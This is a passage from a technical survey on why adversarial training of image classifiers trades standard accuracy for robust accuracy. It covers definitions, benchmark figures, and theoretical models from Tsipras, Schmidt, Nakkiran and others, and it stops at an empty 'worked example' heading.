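# Statistical and computational explanations of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in machine learning

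## Standard accuracy, robust accuracy and the possible causes of a trade-off

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Image classifiers usually lack it. A network that labels photographs almost perfectly may fail after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. The most widely studied remedy is adversarial training, in which engineers train the network on images altered to cause errors. This makes the network resistant to many attacks, but usually increases its mistakes on ordinary images.

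*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) summed up the situation at the time in a table for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy, test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Standard accuracy, training images | 100% | 100% |
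| Robust accuracy, training images | not reported | 100% |

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every allowed alteration, which here means shifting each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The 95.2%, 87.3% and 45.8% match the results that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported for a wide residual network.

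Later models have improved on these numbers. In April 2026 the top entry for CIFAR-10 on the public leaderboard RobustBench reached 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy, with the help of 300 million synthetic training images. An ordinary network on the same list had 94.78% standard and 0.0% robust accuracy. The loss in standard accuracy has shrunk but not disappeared. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture and found the CIFAR-10 models 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average. Only two of the 184 robust models with such a baseline beat it, both by about 0.4 points. Just over half of the baselines have a related architecture rather than the same one, but on CIFAR-10 the exact matches alone give a similar gap of 7.92 points.

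### Definitions

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label and $f$ a classifier, with the pairs $(x,y)$ coming from some fixed distribution. The standard error of $f$ is $\Pr[f(x)\neq y]$, the chance of a mistake on a fresh, unaltered input. Robust error also depends on a perturbation set $B(x)$, which contains every altered version of $x$ open to the adversary. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define it as

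$$\Pr\big[\text{there is an } x'\in B(x) \text{ with } f(x')\neq y\big].$$

For images, the perturbation set is usually the $\ell_\infty$ ball, which contains every $x'$ in which no pixel value differs from that of $x$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The unaltered input belongs to its own perturbation set, so robust error can never be lower than standard error. Some gap between standard and robust accuracy is therefore expected, but its size needs explaining.

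*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) begins with a second convention, which counts an error when the classifier's answer at the altered input differs from the true label of that altered input. The true labelling rule then has zero robust error, so perfect accuracy never conflicts with robustness. Experiments on images instead score the network against the label of the original image, so the two can conflict whenever the adversary can push an input across a true class boundary.

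Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $L$ for its loss (a smooth measure of how wrong an answer is), the goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, an average over the training images replaces the expectation, and projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the maximum. PGD starts from a random point in $B(x)$. Each step computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into $B(x)$ if it has left. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon=8$, then updated $\theta$ on the altered images as in ordinary training. Theorists mostly study an idealised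 version, robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which picks from a given class the model with the fewest robust errors on the training set, however long the search takes.

Because PGD may miss the worst alteration, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The network with 87.3% standard accuracy had a robust accuracy of 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, and lists the model from the same paper at 44.04%.

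The natural benchmark for standard accuracy is the Bayes classifier, which assigns to each $x$ the label most probable given $x$. No classifier has a lower standard error. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that it also has the lowest possible robust error if no allowed alteration changes the most probable label. In that case, no allowed alteration changes the Bayes classifier's prediction, so its robust error equals its standard error. The robust error of any other classifier $f$ is at least $f$'s standard error, which is at least that of the Bayes classifier, so $f$ cannot have a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier. If the condition fails, there may be a population conflict, which is a trade-off that remains even with unlimited data and computation because no single predictor is best for both goals.

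Real learners have limited data and limited computing time, and the theory treats these limits separately. Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a stated error, regardless of computing time. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that nobody can yet prove strong lower bounds against general computation, so proofs that no efficient algorithm exists rest on unproven assumptions at least as strong as P ≠ NP. Unconditional proofs are possible for restricted learners, such as those in the statistical query (SQ) model, where an algorithm sees only approximate averages over the data, never single examples.

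In a convex minimisation problem, every local minimum is global. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so when a network performs poorly, training may have got stuck at a poor solution. This cannot happen in a convex problem, so any trade-off that remains there must have another cause.

### Two puzzles, often run together

The 2019 table contains two different failures.

- **Puzzle A:** why is robust accuracy so hard to obtain? Adversarial training reached 100% on the training images and only 45.8% on fresh ones.
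- **Puzzle B:** why does the pursuit of robust accuracy lower standard accuracy? The same training cost 7.9 points on images that nobody had touched.

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) treats robust generalisation and standard generalisation as separate questions, and Raghunathan and colleagues also distinguish them. Many discussions of "the trade-off" conflate the two, which is a mistake because a cause of the first need not be a cause of the second.

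Schmidt and colleagues study two overlapping Gaussian clouds of points, one per class, in which a robust classifier needs far more training examples than an ordinary one. The same method, averaging the training points after multiplying each by its label (+1 or −1), works for both standard and robust classification. Extra examples make the resulting classifier more robust without reducing its standard accuracy, so the two goals do not conflict here. By contrast, Raghunathan and colleagues built a convex regression problem in which robust training improves robustness but, with few examples, raises the standard error.

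On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, the gap between standard and robust accuracy is fairly small, and robust training need not reduce standard accuracy. Mądry and colleagues obtained 98.8% standard accuracy and 89.3% accuracy under their strongest direct attack. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST lowered the standard error, most of all when training images were scarce. An earlier group had reported a drop in standard accuracy, which Raghunathan and colleagues traced to a poor choice of starting weights, from which adversarial training had not converged. Robust training therefore does not always reduce standard accuracy, and at least one reported reduction was due to an optimisation failure.

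### The candidate causes

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed four hypotheses for why all known classifiers were vulnerable (puzzle A). Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, added the possibility that a robust classifier exists, and is even easy to write down, but no efficient program can compute its answers. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, presented the resulting five cases as possible "worlds". Nakkiran's own paper adds a sixth cause. The last column of the table below restates each cause for puzzle B, which the original lists did not address.

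| Cause of low robust accuracy (A) | Hypothesis in Bubeck and colleagues | World in Degwekar and colleagues | Counterpart for the drop in standard accuracy (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | 1 | 1 | No single classifier is best for both goals |
| One exists, but no efficient program computes it | – | 2 | Every classifier good at both takes too long to run |
| Learning it takes too many samples | 2 | 3 | Robust training needs more samples for the same standard accuracy |
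| Learning it takes too much computation | 3 | 4 | The data suffice, but no efficient algorithm finds a classifier good at both |
| The right algorithm has not turned up yet | 4 | 5 | A better training method would remove the drop |
| The model class is too simple | – | – | No member of the class is good at both |

The first possible cause, that no robust classifier exists, seems not to apply to natural images, because people easily recognise slightly altered photographs, though they make errors too. The support for this cause comes from idealised models. Bubeck and colleagues discuss one by Fawzi and co-authors, in which a smooth function turns Gaussian noise into images and every classifier is vulnerable to perturbations of a certain size. That size grows with how sharply the function can stretch its input, and Bubeck and colleagues suspect that the stretch is so large for real images that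 the theorem implies little about small perturbations.

Human vision is also evidence against the second cause, if we accept that the brain is an efficient computer. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) still lists as open the general question of whether every robust function has an approximation that is both robust and easy to compute.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that robust learning can require about $\sqrt d$ times as many examples as ordinary learning in their $d$-dimensional Gaussian problem. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robustness increases the sample complexity by at most a constant factor. The two results are compatible because the later theorem compares the worst cases over all distributions for robust and ordinary learning, whereas the Gaussian problem is a single case that is easy for ordinary learning and that robustness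 makes harder.

Bubeck and colleagues proved that the computational cause is possible by constructing a task that is easy to learn in the ordinary way but hard to learn robustly. A learner with unlimited time could learn it robustly from few examples, but no efficient algorithm in the statistical query (SQ) model can. The construction does not establish whether photographs resemble this task.

The fifth cause is what remains after the others are accounted for, and researchers can establish it only by finding a better algorithm. Several causes in the table, including this one, could together explain the rise on RobustBench from 44.04% to 73.71%, because the later model has a far deeper network and uses hundreds of millions of extra images.

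### A model class that is too simple

Nakkiran's example for the sixth cause can be checked by hand. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each of the $n$ coordinates of $x$ independently equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. The adversary may move every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$. The simple class consists of linear rules, which output the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates.

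Classifying by the sum of all the coordinates gives a standard error that shrinks exponentially in $n$. But the sum lies only about $0.02n$ on the correct side of zero ($0.51n$ minus $0.49n$), and the adversary can shift it by $n/2$. Nakkiran proves that every linear rule has a robust error above some fixed constant, however large $n$ is. A slightly more complex rule, which rounds each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ before adding, is robust because the rounding undoes all of the adversary's changes.

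The example produces puzzle B too. Consider linear rules that simply add up some chosen subset of the coordinates. A larger subset lowers the standard error, but it also gives the adversary more coordinates to push. For all these rules, with a constant $\gamma$ that does not depend on $n$,

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{standard error})^{\gamma} \;\geq\; 1,$$

so a standard error near zero forces a robust error near one. The task itself contains no conflict, since the rounding rule is excellent on both counts. The conflict exists only inside the class.

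Something similar happens in real networks if they are small enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest MNIST networks against PGD, the networks assigned the same class to every image, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. This did not happen with larger networks.

Raghunathan and colleagues think that the CIFAR-10 table rules out this cause for large networks, because a class that reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training set must be rich enough. The table is reasonable evidence, but fitting the training set robustly is easier than being robust on fresh data. Nakkiran's example shows this. Given a single training point $(x,y)$, the linear rule with weights $yx$ scores it correctly by a margin of $n$, and the adversary can remove only $n/2$. The rule is therefore perfectly robust on its training set, even though no linear rule is robust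 on the population. Robustly fitting 50,000 photographs is much stronger evidence than fitting one point, but it does not prove that the class contains a good robust classifier. On the theoretical side, *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves that with a flexible enough class, robust classifiers lose at most an amount of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in a geometric notion of accuracy, which is not the same as standard accuracy.

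Bubeck and colleagues called their four hypotheses "mutually exclusive". This is true for a precisely specified task with a fixed threshold for success, because each hypothesis depends on yes-or-no questions such as whether a robust classifier exists. Nakkiran notes that his sixth cause, simplicity, can hold at the same time as the computational cause, since gradient descent might be too weak to find robust networks and also tend to find networks too simple to be robust. Degwekar and colleagues add that their worlds are coarse, with polynomial time standing in for efficiency and a large constant accuracy for success. A loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 could have several causes, with a shortage of data accounting for some of the points and weak optimisation for others.

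## The view that the two goals conflict even with unlimited data

The most pessimistic explanation of the drop in standard accuracy is a population conflict, which neither more data nor more computing time could remove. The best-known argument for it is in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which constructs a distribution on which every classifier faces this conflict.

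### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and an input has $d+1$ features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}\;\;\,y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1)\ \text{independently.}$$

If $p=0.95$, the first feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Let $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, which is 0.03 for $d=10{,}000$. Each of the other $d$ features is then nearly useless alone, because its mean $\eta y$ is tiny compared with its standard deviation of 1. But their average predicts the label better than the first feature does. It has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time.

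Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon=2\eta$, which is 0.06 here. Subtracting $2\eta y$ from a weak feature moves its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The weak features then have the distribution of the opposite label, and the sign of their average is wrong more than 99% of the time. The first feature keeps its sign, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn $+1$ into $-1$.

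The weakness is not peculiar to averaging. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier whatsoever with a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with a standard error of 1% therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with a standard error of 4% has at most 76%. At a standard error of 5% the bound is 95%, and the rule that outputs $x_1$ attains it, with 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

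The proof is short. Let $\alpha$ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose first feature agrees with the label, and $\beta$ its error rate on unaltered inputs whose first feature disagrees. Then

$$\text{standard error}=p\,\alpha+(1-p)\,\beta .$$

Next, take an input with $y=+1$ and $x_1=+1$, and let the adversary flip the weak features. The altered input has the same distribution as an unaltered input with $y=-1$ and $x_1=+1$. This is the step that forces the conflict. A classifier must answer $+1$ equally often in both situations, and that answer is correct in one and an error in the other. Its accuracy on altered inputs whose first feature agrees with the label is therefore $\beta$, and by the same argument its accuracy on the rest is $\alpha$, which gives

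$$\text{accuracy under this attack}=p\,\beta+(1-p)\,\alpha .$$

An error rate of 1% on unaltered inputs allows $\beta$ to be at most 0.2, since inputs with a misleading first feature make up only 5% of the data. Under attack, 95% of cases are altered inputs that look just like those rare natural ones but have the opposite label, so a classifier that gets the natural ones right gets the altered ones wrong. The altered inputs therefore contribute at most $0.95\times0.2=0.19$ to accuracy under attack.

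This argument does not depend on sample size. The same paper also analyses training a linear support vector machine (a linear classifier with a convex training loss) on this distribution with unlimited data. When $\eta\ge4/\sqrt d$ and $p\le0.975$, ordinary training produces standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight and produces accuracy $p$ on both measures. With $p=0.95$, its standard accuracy is more than four points lower than that of ordinary training, and poor optimisation does not explain the gap because the problem is convex.

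### Other distributions with a conflict

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler example. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. The Bayes classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a piece with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% on both measures, and no classifier has a lower robust error. The example has no noise, since the input determines the label. The conflict arises because the adversary can change the true label, and it disappears if the classifier is scored against the true label of the altered input.

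The two goals can also conflict in ordinary Gaussian models. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) considers two Gaussian clouds with centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and an adversary who can move each point a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$. The best robust classifier is the Bayes classifier for clouds whose centres have each moved $\varepsilon$ towards the midpoint. If the classes are equally common, the boundary stays halfway between the centres and one classifier is best for both goals. If one class is rarer, moving the centres together gives class frequency more influence and shifts the boundary towards the rare class. Suppose that 90% of points belong to one class, each centre lies two standard deviations from the midpoint, and $\varepsilon$ is one standard deviation. Switching from the ordinary Bayes classifier to the best robust classifier then raises standard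 error from 1.2% to 1.9% and lowers robust error from 8.7% to 7.0%.

Unequal variances have a similar effect even when the classes are balanced. If the correctly signed input $yx$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the Bayes classifier weights the coordinates by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The best robust classifier against a Euclidean adversary uses

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an adversary and grows with the adversary's budget. Consider one coordinate with mean 1 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Both have the same ratio of mean to standard deviation, so they are equally informative, and the Bayes classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10. That large second weight magnifies any change the adversary makes to the second coordinate. For a budget of about 0.51, $\tau$ equals 1 and the weights become 0.50 and 0.10. Standard error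 rises from 7.9% to 15.4%, and robust error falls from 98.6% to 30.9%.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, shows that adversarial training causes the same loss in a linear transformer, a simplified version of the network behind current language models that theorists can analyse. The network receives labelled examples from a new task in its input and classifies a further point without changing its parameters. Kumano proves that, even with infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many examples per task, adversarial training leaves the standard error a constant amount above the minimum whenever $\mu$ has components in directions with at least two different variances. If only one variance is involved, as when $\Sigma$ is the identity, there is no such loss. The robust rule the transformer learns is the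 best among all classifiers, so the loss is not due to the transformer's limitations.

In the same paper, transformers with ordinary attention also lost standard accuracy on real images. On two-class tasks from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop about the size of the variation between runs. These networks were trained on limited data, so the theorem alone does not explain the drops.

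In these Gaussian models, the two goals agree only when the data have a symmetry, such as equal class sizes or equal variances, that there is no particular reason to expect in real data. The models do not determine how large the conflict is at the perturbation sizes that matter for photographs.

### The argument from images

Tsipras and colleagues also measured standard accuracy as they varied the number of training images. With few images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. With more images the benefit shrank, and beyond some point the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones. If a shortage of data fully explained this loss of accuracy, the loss should shrink as data are added, so the results support a conflict that remains even with unlimited data. But the experiments stop at the size of the existing data sets, and a loss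 that grows up to 50,000 images may still shrink with more.

The loss in standard accuracy also grew with the strength of the adversary. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, standard accuracy was 92.2% without an adversary, 89.6% when the adversary could change each colour value by up to 2 steps out of 255, 86.5% at 4 steps and 79.6% at 8. At 8 steps, mixing unaltered images into each training batch raised standard accuracy to 84.7% but reduced robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

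One objection is that people classify photographs accurately and robustly, so a classifier good at both must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people make more mistakes than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use faint patterns that people ignore. A network that had to ignore those patterns too would lose its advantage. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's networks could still lose accuracy when made robust, provided that they owe their accuracy to such patterns. This is a plausible but weaker claim, because it concerns which features networks learn, and a better network might not lose accuracy.

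They looked for the mechanism in a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only slightly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave weight only to pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold set by $\varepsilon$. When the researchers trained ordinary classifiers on only the most correlated pixels and then added less correlated ones, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. So the mechanism in the theoretical model also operates on real data, at least in linear classifiers.

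### A conflict that richer classifiers escape

The restriction to linear classifiers matters because in Nakkiran's example every linear rule is vulnerable, but a rule that first rounds each coordinate is not. Like the distribution above, his has many coordinates that each carry a little information about the label. But his coordinates are always $+1$ or $-1$, so when the adversary moves one by $\tfrac12$, it takes a value that never occurs naturally, and a classifier can undo the change. With Gaussian noise, a shifted feature looks like any other, so a classifier can't undo the shift in this way. An experimenter who tried only linear rules would see a trade-off on both distributions and could not tell that Nakkiran's contains no population conflict.

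Rounding may look like a trick that works only for such artificial data, and Nakkiran gives a second construction to answer this. Let $g$ be a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each string of $n$ bits and that no program can predict noticeably better than by guessing unless it runs for exponential time. A function chosen at random will do. Draw a random string $z$, let the label be $g(z)$, and let the input be

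$$x=(\varepsilon\, g(z),\ z).$$

An ordinary classifier can predict the label from the first coordinate alone and never make a standard error. An adversary who can change each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can remove the information in that coordinate. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the bits of $z$ can still be recovered, and they determine the label, so there is a classifier with no robust error and no standard error. But it must compute $g$, which takes exponential time, and any faster classifier has a robust error close to one half.

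Nakkiran admits that nature is unlikely to produce such a function, but suggests that a function too hard for neural networks of a certain size would have the same effect on those networks. He rejects the view that robustness and accuracy conflict for images even with unlimited data, because people seem to classify images robustly. This does not refute Tsipras and colleagues, who accept that people are robust but question whether people are as accurate as a classifier can be.

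### How large can a population conflict be?

In every population conflict described here, some allowed alterations change the most probable label. When no allowed alteration does this, the Bayes classifier is optimal for both accuracy and robustness. A small extension of that argument limits the conflict when such alterations exist for only some inputs.

Let $\kappa$ be the share of inputs for which some allowed alteration changes the most probable label. For all other inputs, the Bayes classifier gives the same answer throughout the perturbation set, so its robust error exceeds its standard error by at most $\kappa$. If $f^*$ is the classifier with the lowest robust error, then

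$$\text{standard error of } f^*\;\le\;\text{robust error of } f^*\;\le\;\text{robust error of Bayes}\;\le\;\text{standard error of Bayes}+\kappa .$$

A population conflict can therefore lower standard accuracy by at most $\kappa$. For it to explain all of the 7.9 points lost on CIFAR-10 in the 2019 table, at least 7.9% of photographs, about one in thirteen, would have to lie within 8 colour steps of an image with a different most probable label. People hardly notice changes of that size, so in each of those photographs a pattern too faint for people to see would have to outweigh everything they do see. This may be true of some images, but one in thirteen seems high.

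Weakening the robustness requirement can also avoid the conflict. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) defines a "neighborhood preserving" classifier, which is as robust as possible among those that match the Bayes classifier's standard accuracy. In effect, the perturbation set varies from input to input so that robustness never reduces accuracy.

Other results show that the conflict shrinks as the adversary weakens. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) considers the set of inputs that a two-class classifier labels positive. It proves that, as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, this set for the best robust classifier converges to the set for the Bayes classifier in Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point of one set lies from the other set. The paper's bound on this distance is of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$,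 which hardly shrinks with $\varepsilon$ when the dimension $d$ is in the thousands. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, by Morris, Murray and Kerrek Stinson, improves the bound to order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the Bayes classifier's boundary may have corners, and to order $\varepsilon$ if it is smooth. The proof assumes that the two classes have continuous densities and that the difference between the densities changes at a definite rate across the boundary.

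These bounds on the boundary's position also imply that standard accuracy falls very little when $\varepsilon$ is sufficiently small. Choosing the less likely label near the Bayes boundary adds little error because the two labels are almost equally probable there. If the boundary moves by a small distance $s$, the affected strip has a width of order $s$ and the extra error at each point in it is also of order $s$, so the loss of standard accuracy within a bounded region is of order $s^2$. This loss is of order $\varepsilon$ in the case with corners and $\varepsilon^2$ in the smooth case.

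The usual values of $\varepsilon$ may be too large for the bound to be useful. In the smooth case, the constant in front of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $d$. A CIFAR-10 image has $d=3{,}072$ colour values, so if each is scaled to between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=8/255$, $d\varepsilon$ is about 96. Unless the remaining factor is very small, the bound is too loose to be informative for such images. The version for finite data requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, that number would have thousands of digits.

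The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris, Murray and Stinson count it among the earlier results about simple classifiers that their own bound complements. The two results are compatible because the theorem needs $\varepsilon\ge2\eta$, with $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt d$, so $d\varepsilon$ grows with the dimension and a bound of order $d\varepsilon$ is too loose to rule out a conflict. The first feature in the theorem also takes only two values, which violates their assumption of continuous densities. A conflict must fade as the adversary becomes very weak, but it can be severe against an adversary who is still weak by ordinary standards.

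### Are the classes in real data far apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tried to settle the question for images by measuring how far apart the classes are. For each training or test image, they found the nearest training image of a different class, defining distance as the largest difference in any single colour value.

| Data set | Usual $\varepsilon$ | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
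|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |

The smallest distance exceeds $2\varepsilon$ in every dataset, so changing two images from different classes by at most $\varepsilon$ each cannot make them identical. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training examples: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also contained three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

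Yang and colleagues then prove that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$ if the classes themselves, not only the samples, are at least $2r$ apart. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. A change smaller than $r$ leaves the input less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the answer stays the same. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. In their view, the model of Tsipras and colleagues does not apply to images because its Gaussian features have unlimited range and its classes overlap.

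The weak point is the inference from separated samples to separated classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution, but the problem is more serious than that, because data from the Tsipras model would pass the same test. Suppose we draw 25,000 points from each class with $d=10{,}000$. Two points from opposite classes differ in every weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and across 10,000 features the largest difference is almost never small. The closest pair of opposite points would be more than 4 apart, while $2\varepsilon$ is only 0.12. By this measure the sample is better separated than any of the four image sets, yet robustness and accuracy provably conflict on the distribution it came from. In thousands of dimensions, independent samples are far apart whether or not their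 distributions overlap. The measurements therefore show little more than that near-duplicates with different labels are rare.

The paper's training experiments are better evidence against a population conflict. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, to several robust training methods. On SVHN, dropout raised the standard accuracy of one version of TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' method, from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, the same version's standard accuracy rose from 85.6% to 86.4% and its robust accuracy from 46.6% to 49.0%. If a population conflict had been what limited the original models, no change to the training could have raised both accuracies. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to poor generalisation from the training images, and *Intriguing Properties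 of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly stresses the amount of training data.

The same reasoning applies to RobustBench. The leading CIFAR-10 model of April 2026 has much higher standard and robust accuracy than the 2017 network, so a population conflict cannot have caused the older network's loss of standard accuracy. The newer model has 73.71% robust accuracy, and its standard accuracy is about 1.5 points below that of the ordinary network in the 2019 table. A conflict can therefore force a classifier with that much robust accuracy to lose at most about 1.5 points relative to the ordinary network. The conflict may be larger for classifiers closer to perfect robustness.

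## The view that robustness needs more data: the Gaussian model

A learner may have too few examples to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even if one exists. Schmidt and colleagues think this at least partly explains the low robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They support the claim with two artificial distributions. On the first, every algorithm needs many more examples to become robust than to become accurate. On the second, linear classifiers have the same problem, but a small change to the classifier removes it.

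### Two Gaussian classes

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input $x$ is Gaussian with mean $y\theta$ and covariance $\sigma^2 I$ in $d$ dimensions. The learner does not know $\theta$, a vector of length $\sqrt d$ whose coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise level is $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ for some small constant $c$, so in high dimensions the noise in any one coordinate is much larger than the signal.

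The learner multiplies each of the $n$ training points by its label and takes the average,

$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i=\theta+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,g,$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent Gaussian errors with variance 1. It then classifies a fresh input by the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$. This answer is right when the score $y\langle w,x\rangle$ is positive. The score has mean $\langle w,\theta\rangle$, which is the classifier's margin, and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. An adversary who can change every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ does best to push each one against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The robust error is therefore

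$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, state this formula for more general covariances and perturbation sets. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the standard error.

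A single example is enough for high standard accuracy. With $n=1$, $\|w\|_2$ is about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the score has a mean of about $d$ and a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2\sqrt d=c^2d$. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is therefore about $1/c^2$ for every $d$, and the standard classification error is below 1% if $c$ is below about 0.65.

Robustness is more expensive. While the estimation errors dominate, the average absolute weight is about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the adversary removes about $0.8\,\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$ from a margin of about $d$. Some margin is left only if

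$$n>0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2=0.64\,c^2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d .$$

On an unaltered input, the estimation errors in different coordinates largely cancel, and their total effect grows like $\sqrt d$. Under attack they matter much more, because the adversary chooses the sign of each change according to the sign of the corresponding weight. The effects then all add up, and the total grows like $d$.

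A learner that knew $\theta$ would not have this difficulty. A vector of length $\sqrt d$ has $\|\theta\|_1\le d$, so against the weights $\theta$ the adversary can remove at most $\varepsilon d$ from a margin of exactly $d$. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, at least three quarters of the margin remains, and the noise in the score is only $\sigma\sqrt d=c\,d^{3/4}$. So an excellent robust classifier exists, and it is linear and takes almost no time to compute. The learner misses it only because of the error in estimating $\theta$. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) derives the same scaling but puts the adversary's effect on the $\theta$ part of the score at $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. This holds only if $\theta$ has a single non-zero coordinate, and the effect is $\varepsilon d$ if all coordinates equal 1. The correction doesn't change the scaling, because $\varepsilon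 d$ is still less than $d$.

Schmidt and colleagues prove bounds in both directions. If $\sigma\le d^{1/4}/32$ and $\varepsilon$ lies between $\tfrac14d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, averaging achieves a robust error of at most 1% from $64\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples. For smaller $\varepsilon$, one example is enough. Conversely, every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$ if

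$$n\le\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d},$$

which is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$. The two bounds differ by a factor of order $\log d$, apart from constants.

### A worked example

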